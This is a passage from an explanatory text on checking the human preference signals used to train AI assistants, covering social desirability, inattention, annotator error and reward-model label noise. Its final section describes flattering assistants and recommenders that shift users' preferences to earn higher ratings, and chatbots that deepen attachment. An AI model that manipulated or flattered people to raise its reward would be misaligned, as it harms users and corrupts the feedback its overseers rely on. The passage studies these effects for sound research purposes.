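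Hiding the choices from the researchers therefore did not make people selfish in the open version, but letting them avoid knowing the consequences did. We would expect this if people give partly to protect their opinion of themselves. The evidence is thin, however, because the percentages represent only seven of nine people and two of nine. The choosers could also have cared what the other player would think of whoever made the choice, even if that player would never learn their name.

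An analyst can adapt this design to test whether someone who says they want candor really does. Suppose the assistant shows Maria a short, friendly assessment and a button, free to use, labelled "Show the main risks". If she says she values criticism but rarely clicks the button, her statement may describe the person she would like to be. She may also have another reason not to click, such as already knowing the risks, so the test works best with information that is new to her.

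### Identical chocolate with a fair-trade label

Enax, Krapp and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of social sustainability signaling on neural valuation signals and taste-experience*, measured bids, taste ratings and brain activity in one group of 40 people. They gave each participant €25 and showed them 40 foods in a brain scanner, once with a fair-trade emblem and once without. Participants bid on every item, and the researchers later held a real auction for three randomly selected products. The emblem raised bids by about 39 cents on average. It also increased activity in the ventral striatum, one of the reward regions that responded to prices in the wine experiment.

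After the scan, participants tasted two samples of the same chocolate, one presented as fair trade and the other as conventionally produced. They gave the "fair-trade" sample a median pleasantness rating of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the other. They also rated the "fair-trade" sample's taste as more intense. An analyst comparing bids, ratings and brain activity would have found a preference for the fair-trade version in all three.

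Social desirability could explain this agreement, since buying and enjoying ethical food makes a good impression. Several other explanations are possible:

- *A real preference for fair trade.* People may care about the workers who produce their food and be willing to pay for better conditions. In that case, the higher bids contain no error.
- *Expectations of quality.* People may assume that fair-trade chocolate is better made, and taste what they expect. Participants expected a more intense taste from it, but the difference in expected pleasantness was not statistically significant.
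- *Visual attention.* The emblem was colorful, and the other products had no emblem at all. The ventral striatum also responds to things that stand out. However, activity in part of it rose with the extra amount a person would pay for the fair-trade version, which is hard to explain by attention alone.

Enax and colleagues argue that people would find it difficult to control such brain activity deliberately. This is a reason to doubt that impression management caused the neural response, but a sincere feeling of virtue could still activate the same regions. They also cite an experiment in which an organic label improved taste ratings for coffee even when participants were anonymous, which again counts mainly against impression management. Nobody was in the scanner during the tasting, so the study has no brain data on whether the chocolate itself produced a different response.

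An analyst could narrow down the causes by adding an equally colorful emblem with no ethical meaning and having some participants taste and rate the chocolate in private. If the ethical emblem has a larger effect than the neutral one only when others are watching, impression management is the most likely explanation. If it has the same advantage in private, then self-image, expectations and real concern for workers all remain possible.

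### List experiments

Survey researchers often use a *list experiment* to let people admit something without anyone learning their individual answer. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many users would rather hear praise than honest criticism. The analyst randomly divides 2,000 users into two groups and asks each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones.

The first group sees four harmless statements:

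- I prefer tea to coffee.
- I like working with music on.
- I have a pet.
- I usually get up before six.

The second group sees the same four, plus "I would rather hear praise for my work than honest criticism".

Suppose the first group reports an average of 1.90 true statements and the second an average of 2.28. Because the analyst assigned the groups at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.90 in both. The difference of 0.38 means that the sensitive statement is true for an estimated 38% of users. If only 20% of a third group of 1,000 users agree with the statement when asked directly, then an estimated 18% of users hide that it is true for them.

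The protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 29% to 47%. A direct question could get an equally narrow margin with only about 80 people, but its estimate would be wrong if people were hiding the truth.

The estimate also assumes that people count honestly and that adding the sensitive statement does not change how they count the others. The first assumption can fail when all the harmless statements are true of someone, because an answer of five would then reveal that the sensitive one is true too. Analysts can reduce this risk by including one harmless statement that is true of few people and one that is true of most, which makes extreme counts rare.

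A list experiment cannot show which users prefer praise, so a developer can't use it to correct an individual's ratings or to train a reward model on single comparisons. It is more useful for checking a group's stated preferences. Even then, it can't correct people's mistaken beliefs about themselves, because it only hides their answers from others. If Maria wrongly believes that she welcomes criticism, she will still leave the fifth statement out of her count.

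### Signaling what the researcher hopes to see

Participants may also try to produce the result that researchers seem to want, which economists call an *experimenter demand effect*. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) distinguish this from social desirability in the narrower sense, where people do what they consider moral or admirable whether or not it helps the researcher. They note that their method for measuring demand effects can be adapted to other beliefs that participants may form.

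The method deliberately produces a demand effect in both directions. Let a be the average action that people would take if they had no wish to please the researcher. The analyst cannot observe a, because people may already be guessing what the study is about. The analyst therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Tell one random group that the researchers expect people who read these instructions to do *more* of something than they normally would. Call their average action a⁺.
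2. Tell another random group that the researchers expect *less*. Call their average action a⁻.
3. Conclude that a lies between a⁻ and a⁺.

The conclusion holds only if participants, on average, go along with the researcher's wishes rather than defy them, and if the explicit message is at least as informative as any hint they have already picked up. If the study's design strongly suggests that generosity is the right answer, a mild message asking for selfishness might not undo that effect, and *a* could lie outside the bounds.

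To bound a difference between two conditions, the analyst combines the opposite extremes. If a₁ and a₀ are the undistorted actions in the two conditions, then

a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ a₁ − a₀ ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

For example, suppose separate groups of users rate Maria's two answers, and the messages move A's average rating between 6.1 and 6.4 and B's between 6.9 and 7.3. If the assumptions hold, B's undistorted lead is between 0.5 points (6.9 − 6.4) and 1.2 points (7.3 − 6.1), so users' wish to please the researcher could not have created the whole lead.

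De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on eleven standard tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and pressing keys for pay, with about 19,000 participants in total. In the weak message, they stated an expectation, as in step 1. In the strong message, they told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than they normally would. The distance between the two bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak message and 0.6 with the strong one. Across tasks, it ranged from almost zero to 0.29 with the weak message and from 0.23 to 1.06 with the strong one.

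De Quidt and colleagues estimated that paying people by results raised their effort by 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations under the weak message and by 0.23 to 1.21 under the strong one. Both ranges exclude zero, so even the wider one supports the conclusion that people work harder for pay. In a separate test, the same people decided before and after a strong message. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved the other way.

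Participants responded about as much to the messages when real money was at stake as when their choices were hypothetical, so modest payments don't protect choices from this bias. Responses to the strong message were particularly large when people decided how much money to share, which suggests that demand is a greater concern for signals with a moral side.

Later studies mostly support the view that such effects are small. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that telling people the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their behavior, judgments or attitudes. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, researchers sent strong messages in opposite directions to the two conditions. The messages did not eliminate or reverse any real effect in a laboratory or on two online platforms, but they sometimes produced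 a false effect in large online samples. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is usually enough to deal with the problem.

This reassurance applies to participants who get a few hints in a short study. Annotators may work for months under detailed guidelines, for a client who can reject their work. They know much more clearly what the client wants, so the weak message may not be strong enough to bound their bias.

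### What annotators and AI interviewers change

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their responses when they believed these would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they approved of. Such annotators may be answering a question about how an AI system should treat people in general, rather than trying to impress anyone. A developer who wants to know what the annotators themselves like would then misread their answers.

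Other annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research showing that people without an opinion often give one anyway, to cooperate or avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset about harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. This shows how much unreliable answers can matter, but not that politeness caused them. A developer could test for politeness by offering a "no preference" option to a random half of annotators and comparing the two groups' answers.

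Replacing a human interviewer with an AI removes one person who might judge the answers. In an interview study in *MimiTalk* (2025), people spoke more frankly to an AI interviewer than to a human about topics such as academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. Fast Company Middle East reports that after one set of AI-led interviews, half of the participants said they would prefer an AI interviewer next time, about 15% preferred a human and about 35% were indifferent. The researcher Jaravel attributed the preference for AI to participants' feeling that it would not judge them. In follow-up surveys for *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a person.

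People can feel comfortable and still answer inaccurately, and none of these results compares their answers with the truth. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists sensitive topics among their promising uses. But people can be polite to software too. For *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), researchers assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked follow-up questions and sorted their answers into categories during the conversation. The chatbots applied slightly too many categories because respondents tended to agree with them. So if an AI interviewer suggests to Maria that she values honest feedback, she may say yes out of politeness, as she might to a human interviewer.

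An analyst can test for social desirability bias by randomly assigning people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a private form, with identical wording, and collecting both choices and ratings in each condition. If people choose candid answers more often and rate them higher only when a human is present, the audience is affecting both signals.

### Whether wanting to look good is itself a preference

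Someone could object that none of this is a distortion, because people want to be respected and give up time and money for it. If Maria wants her partner to think she can take criticism, then choosing answer B gives her something she wants.

The model used by de Quidt and colleagues is compatible with this objection. They divide what a person gains from an action into the value of the action itself and the value of pleasing the researcher, and treat both as real. In their keyboard task, they estimated that participants valued pleasing the researcher about as much as a 20% raise on a rate of one cent per 100 points. They note that a researcher sometimes stands in for an authority figure such as an employer. If the aim is to predict how people respond to incentives at work, their wish to please the boss is part of what the study should measure.

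As with the wine labels, the right reference condition depends on how someone will use the estimate, and in this case on whether the audience will still be present. If Maria usually consults the assistant with her partner, her afternoon ratings are a good guide. But if a developer uses those ratings to build an assistant that Maria will consult alone, she will get the criticism but not the respect.

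People also don't always welcome the chance to look good. Many households that received the letter about their neighbors' voting called and asked to be taken off the mailing list. Someone can value the approval they get for voting and still prefer that nobody kept track.

The objection is stronger for self-image, because people's opinions of themselves stay with them everywhere. If Maria feels proud whenever she faces criticism, even in private, that pride is a lasting benefit of a candid assistant and belongs in the estimate, but a false belief that she enjoys criticism does not. An analyst can distinguish the two by asking her to predict how she will feel after a week with a candid assistant, then asking how she feels after using one in private for a week.

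## Checking for limited attention

People can admit things in private that they would otherwise hide, but they still can't report something they never noticed. Suppose answer B is two pages long, and Maria skims it and misses the warning about the rent halfway down the second page. None of the four signals will then reflect the warning. She chooses between the two answers without considering it, rates B as vague and gloomy, feels no alarm, and doesn't mention rent when a researcher asks for her reasons.

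In the statistical model of shared distortion, if the warning would have added 2 points to B, overlooking it distorts B by −2 on every signal. An analyst can't tell from the signals alone whether Maria missed the warning or read it and didn't care, because in both cases it has no effect on her responses. To find out, the analyst has to make the warning harder to miss and see whether her responses change.

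### A sales tax on the shelf

Most American shops leave sales tax out of the price on the shelf and add it at the register. In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, they added a second tag showing the total price, including the 7.375% tax, to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorant products in a Californian supermarket. Shoppers paid the same as before, but sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with similar products in the same aisles and with toiletries in two other stores.

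Chetty and colleagues estimated from ordinary price changes that a 1% price increase reduces sales of such products by 1.59%. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, the tags should have had the same effect as a 7.375% price increase and reduced sales by 11.7% (1.59 × 7.375). Sales actually fell by 7.6%, about 65% of that. Shoppers had therefore been giving the tax roughly 35% of the weight they would give an equal increase in the posted price.

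In a separate survey, the typical shopper correctly identified whether the tax applied for seven out of eight products. But when Chetty and colleagues asked students to work out the bill for two products in a photograph, only 18% came within 25 cents of the correct total with the ordinary tags, compared with 75% with the new tags that showed the price with tax. An analyst who tested only shoppers' knowledge of the tax would have wrongly concluded that they took it into account.

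Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of unfamiliar tags might also have put shoppers off, so they looked for the same pattern in beer consumption between 1970 and 2003. American states tax beer twice, with an excise tax that is part of the posted price and a sales tax that usually isn't. When the excise tax raised the total price by 1%, consumption fell by 0.87%, but an equal increase from the sales tax reduced it by only 0.20%. The second figure rises to 0.33% when adjusted for sales tax also making other goods more expensive. The difference persisted over three-year periods, so people don't seem to learn to allow for the less visible tax.

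To calculate what this inattention costs shoppers, Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose well when they can see the full price. This normative assumption makes the fully visible price the reference condition.

### Inferring attention from choices

People can overlook whole options as well as features. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (*Revealed Attention*, 2012) worked out when an analyst can still learn preferences from such a person's choices. Under their rule, if someone chooses x from a list and removing y changes the choice, then the person had noticed y and prefers x to y.

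The rule depends on an assumption about attention. Let S be the set of available options and Γ(S) the options that the person notices. Masatlioglu and colleagues call Γ an *attention filter* if

Γ(S) = Γ(S without y) whenever y is not in Γ(S)

In words, removing an option that a person had overlooked doesn't change which options they notice. For example, if someone looks only at the first page of search results, deleting a result from the second page leaves what they see unchanged. The rule follows from this. If removing y changes the person's choice, they must be noticing different options, so they had noticed y. Since they noticed y but chose x, they prefer x to y.

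Suppose Maria is choosing premises for her café from a property website, and the analyst sees her choose from four different lists. The last two columns of the table show two explanations that fit all her choices.

| Premises listed | Maria's choice | What she notices if she ranks Station, Harbor, Market | What she notices if she ranks Harbor, Market, Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor, Market, Station | Harbor | Harbor, Market | All three |
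| Harbor, Market | Harbor | Both | Both |
| Market, Station | Market | Market | Both |
| Harbor, Station | Station | Both | Station |

Removing Market from the full list changes her choice from Harbor to Station, so she had noticed Market and prefers Harbor to it. This holds in both explanations, and Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that it holds in every explanation consistent with an attention filter. Station's place in her ranking remains unknown. It could be her favorite, which she overlooks whenever Market is listed, or her last choice.

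The rule can overturn an apparently clear preference. In another of their examples, a customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. The store never puts x there while it has y in stock, so the customer never chooses x when y is available, but sometimes chooses y when x is. An analyst who took these choices at face value would conclude that the customer prefers y to x. But with all four of the store's products in stock, the customer buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the customer buys x. When z sells out too, the customer buys the fourth product, t. By the rule, the customer prefers z to y and x to z, and therefore x to y.

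These inferences are possible only when someone's choice changes in a way that ordinary preferences can't explain. If Maria's choices were perfectly consistent, they would fit someone who compares every option just as well as someone who notices only the option they choose. A lecturer at Columbia University says the model's testable implications may be very weak.

The assumption about attention can also fail, because people may overlook options on a long list that they would notice on a shorter one. Maria might have noticed only Harbor among the three premises, then noticed Station when only two were listed. Removing Market would still change her choice, but she might never have considered Market and might prefer it to Harbor. An analyst can test for this by replacing Market with an obviously unsuitable property, which keeps the list the same length.

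### Swapped choices

Asking people to explain their choices might reveal what they overlooked. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people's explanations match their choices in a standard RLHF task. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed only one response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked the participant to justify choosing it. In four trials per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected.

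Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Their written justifications fell into four groups:

- 35.5% were too general to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it".
- 34.5% described the response that the person had really chosen.
- 21% described the swapped response on the page.
- 9% pointed out the swap.

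In one trial, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and it correctly mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Only the 21% clearly gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Many of the others seem to have remembered their real reasons without noticing the mismatch, or noticed it and said nothing. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 91% probably overstates how often people were unaware. Professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which should make a swap easier to notice.

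Even so, the results show why asking for reasons may not expose an error. The justifications people wrote after undetected swaps were similar in length and timing to those they wrote for their real choices, so a developer reading them would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. Wu also cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Maria can likewise give an honest reason for choosing answer A, such as its clear structure, without revealing that she missed the warning in B.

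AI judges did not reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models, all older than today's leading ones, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some models apparently needed to reread their earlier reasoning to catch the mistake. When Wu had the models state their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Under direct pressure to reconsider, the typical model changed its preference in 91% of trials.

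### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu then tested how wrong training labels affect a reward model. Wu randomly reversed a share of the labels in a set of about 160,000 human comparisons, trained two small models on the result, and tested them on comparisons whose labels had not been reversed. The usual measure of success is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. The following table shows how far accuracy fell.

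| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

A developer could easily miss the first few of these declines. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other. With half the labels reversed, the training data contained no information about which response was better. Using the model trained on that data to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random, although the scores of the responses it picked kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The model also tended to give longer responses higher scores.

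The damage from wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Annotators are probably also most likely to overlook something decisive in close comparisons.

These experiments don't show how many labels are wrong in practice, because annotation platforms don't swap people's choices. Random reversals also differ from a shared distortion. Suppose that 60% of attentive annotators prefer answer B. If a fifth of all labels are reversed at random, B's share falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and B still wins. But if a fifth of the annotators miss the warning about rent and all choose A, B's share falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, and A wins even if the developer collects more labels.

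Pairwise accuracy is also a worse guide when annotators share an oversight. Wu could detect the damage because the test labels were intact. If the annotators who wrote the test labels had also missed the warning, a reward model that had learned their mistake would have looked more accurate than one that had not.

### Length, citations and confidence

People who don't check an answer closely may judge it by features that are easier to see. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who had put a question to AI systems with web search and compared two answers. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. In an analysis of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim next to them (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). These are correlations, and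 answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

The association between length and winning was less than half as strong in *SciArena* (2025), where researchers judged answers about scientific literature, as in Search Arena (0.14 compared with 0.33). The researchers also clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalyzed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), controlling for which models had written the answers and how much their content differed. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of additional citations, but rose by 1.8 points when its citations came from more varied sources. Length had no significant effect. In a second, much smaller dataset, raters penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Raters in both datasets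 had access to the cited sources, which may matter as much as their expertise.

Even experts' choices may not reflect what matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed clinicians' comparisons of medical answers, which the clinicians also rated on specific criteria. In 46% of the comparisons, clinicians rated the answer they chose no higher for harmlessness than the one they rejected. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.59 compared with 0.55, where 0 means no better than guessing).

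The 46% includes ties, and clinicians rated the chosen answer less harmless in only 4% of comparisons and less accurate in only 2%. If two answers are equally safe, choosing the clearer one makes sense. The two groups of features also overlap, since a model that used all of them reached only 0.73. The study therefore shows that a preference often contains no information about safety, but not that clinicians were overlooking dangers.

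Length can also be a sign of quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that about 66% of people's preference for better answers in legal work was associated with length, but good legal answers often need space for exceptions and details. To measure the effect of length itself, a developer would have to add words without adding content.

There is also evidence that style can hide mistakes. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can mask factual errors. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) documents a similar problem with confident wording. Recent evidence on time pressure is scarce. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists time limits and lapses of attention among the causes of annotators' mistakes, but cites a study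 in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries even with unlimited time.

Reward models can exaggerate these tendencies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human judgments with reward models' scores for pairs of responses that differed in one feature. The models' preferences differed most from people's on vagueness and jargon, and least on structured formatting such as lists. So if an assistant writes vague, jargon-filled answers, annotators may not have wanted them.

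### Tired and distressed annotators

Attention also varies over a working day. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This looks like fatigue, but a study of three people labeling sentiment is weak evidence about how annotators compare AI responses.

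Tiredness may produce mostly random errors, which averaging reduces. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that distress could be worse, because it might push many annotators in the same direction. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. There is no direct evidence of this among people who compare AI responses. The paper relies on reports of psychological strain in related jobs, mainly content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material for long hours with little support.

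This example uses made-up parameters to show how the effect would work. Suppose that annotators give 20% of the labels while distressed, and that distress raises the probability of preferring the validating response by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that response then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula for RLHF, a training pressure of 10 would then multiply the odds of the validating response by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

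Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the 3-point shift. Shared conditions could also make the annotators' errors correlated. By the formula for the effective number of signals, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to only about 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a developer who tests the reward model on other labels from the same workforce would miss the problem.

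The hypothesis predicts that an annotator's preference for validating responses grows with the amount of disturbing material they have seen. Companies that employ annotators could test this with their own records. Randomizing the order of tasks would help distinguish this effect from a change in the kinds of conversations annotators judge.

### More time, highlighted omissions, experts and second ratings

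The simplest check is to give a random half of the annotators more time and compare all their signals with the other half's. If choices, ratings and reactions all move towards answer B, hurried reading was probably distorting all of them. If nothing changes, people may still be missing something, as they did in the study of summaries. Paying for good performance may not help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who reviewed an AI system's suggestions showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

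Highlighting an important passage, like the tags in the supermarket, tests for limited attention more directly. An analyst could give three random groups different versions of answer B: one without the warning about rent, one with the warning in its original place, and one with the warning highlighted. Suppose the groups' average ratings of B are 5.0, 5.3 and 6.0. The warning raises the rating by 0.3 points in its usual place and by 1.0 when nobody can miss it, so annotators normally give it about 30% of its full weight. Repeating the calculation for choices and emotional reactions would show whether the same oversight affects them.

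Highlighting may create an experimenter demand effect. The analyst can check this by highlighting a true but trivial sentence for a fourth group. If that also raises the rating, part of the effect comes from the highlighting itself.

An omission from answer A is harder to highlight because there is no passage to mark. Before choosing, annotators could check each answer against a list of topics that a sound assessment should cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests another method, in which two copies of a model critique each other's answers for a human judge. The judge could then learn that A ignores the rent without having to notice the omission unaided. But this helps only if a copy finds the flaw and the judge can tell a serious criticism from a petty one.

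Experts are more likely to notice an omitted drawback or a false claim, especially if they can consult the sources. The results from clinicians suggest asking experts to rate accuracy and safety separately, as well as give an overall preference. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's preference whenever that clinician had rated the rejected answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness, which changed the ranking of the models. This correction uses judgments that the overall preference left out, but it assumes that accuracy and harmlessness should always outweigh everything else.

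Finally, the analyst can ask the same people to judge the answers again a week later, without showing them their earlier judgments. A second rating can reveal lapses caused by tiredness or haste. It is less useful when the answer itself causes the oversight, since Maria may well skim past the same line twice. Highlighting the warning for a random half of the people in the second session would show whether their consistency came from a stable preference or a repeated oversight.

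## Checking for influence by the learning system itself

Framing, motivated reasoning, social desirability and limited attention distort the evidence about what a person wants. A system that learns from people can also change what they want. Suppose Maria has used a flattering assistant every day for three months and grown accustomed to praise. She compares answers A and B again, alone, with plenty of time and with the warning about the rent highlighted. She still continues from A, rates it higher, smiles at it and says she wants more answers like it. All four signals may be accurate, because by now she may really prefer A.

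In the statistical model of shared distortion, the first four causes add an error, d(i), to an option's value, v(i), whereas influence by the learning system can change v(i) itself. A blind rating removes a label and a private form removes an audience, but Maria will have her new preferences in any test. Training can also reward this change, because an assistant can earn high ratings either by giving people what they want or by making them easier to please, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

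### Rewards that change with the person

AI developers usually describe a learning task with a set of situations, or *states*, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proposed a model in which the reward function can change too. It has five parts:

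- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible *cognitive states* of the person. A cognitive state θ includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgments.
- A, the actions available to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to the new states s′ and θ′.
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

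An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges the next action.

Consider an app that shows a user either news or gossip in each of ten periods. At first, the user values news at 6 a period and gossip at 5. After one period of gossip, the user values gossip at 8 from then on and still values news at 6. The table below compares two ways of running the app.

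| Whose preferences count | News every period | Gossip every period |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | 60 | 5 + 9 × 8 = 77 |
| The user's at the start | 60 | 50 |
| The user's at the end | 60 | 80 |

A system that maximizes the user's satisfaction at each moment will show gossip, even though the user originally preferred news. From the second period on, every signal favors gossip. The user picks it when both are available, asks for more of it, rates it higher and enjoys it more. An analyst who starts collecting signals at that point will find that they all agree, with no sign that the user ever preferred news.

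Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Including θ in the model helps a developer predict how the person will change, but choosing which θ to use to evaluate the result still requires a normative assumption.

Existing training methods make this assumption implicitly. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time resemble the first row of the table, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles the last row, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

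The system's choice also depends on its *horizon*, the number of periods it plans for. By the user's preferences at each moment, news scores higher over one period (6 to 5), but gossip scores higher over two (13 to 12). Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases with two cognitive states and a change the person can't reverse. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

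Shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem. If the user picks up a taste for gossip from friends, a system that plans one period ahead will show gossip from then on. Under the standard in the last row, gossip scores higher even over a single period, 8 to 6. A system with a short horizon can also miss delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

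Using the user's original preferences also has drawbacks. If the developer first measures them after the user has discovered gossip, the system will treat a value of 8 as the original and keep showing gossip even if the user later tires of it. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In another example, which they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could lead to harmful influence or make a system too cautious to be useful.

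### Earlier work on recommender systems

Researchers studied this kind of influence in recommender systems before chatbots became common. In a 2014 experiment, Facebook changed the mix of posts that 689,003 users saw, and the emotions in those users' own posts shifted. Other researchers used hand-written rules for how tastes change to simulate users.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning those rules from records of what users had seen and chosen. A developer could then predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. As a baseline, they suggested *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would occur if a system recommended items at random. To score a recommender, they took the value users would place on their chosen items given the preferences it produced,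 and subtracted the value they would place on the same items given the baseline preferences. If the user in the news example would keep their original tastes under the baseline, gossip scores 77 − 50 = 27 and news scores 0. A high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm.

In the paper's simulation, a recommender with a long horizon drove users' preferences toward a single point, and one with a short horizon did the same to a lesser degree. The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse on the paper's measure than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than a version trained to avoid such shifts. All the users were simulated, though, and the paper notes that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

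### A month of conversations with a friendly assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) later ran experiments in which 3,534 British adults talked with chatbots. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly *relationship-seeking*. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. In one trial, 2,028 people talked with a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

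The following table shows how the relationship-seeking versions compared with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Ratings stayed stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
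| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to repeat it. Here, liking fell as wanting grew: with use, people found the warmer models less engaging but became sadder to leave them. The month of conversations with them had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. A single conversation had no significant effect on whether people intended to seek AI companionship a month later, so the change in intentions seems to require repeated exposure.

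Triangulation could have helped here because the signals did not all move together. An analyst who compared ratings of enjoyment with sadness at parting, week by week, would have noticed that something was wrong. Data from the first session alone would have been misleading, because the warmer models had their largest advantage in engagement then. Developers typically collect feedback on single interactions, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that this feedback overstates people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior.

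Some of the evidence on wanting is weaker than it looks. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23.0% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, but about a quarter would do so if the trends were just noise, since liking and wanting can rise or fall in four combinations. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative: for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person came to want the model more while liking it less.

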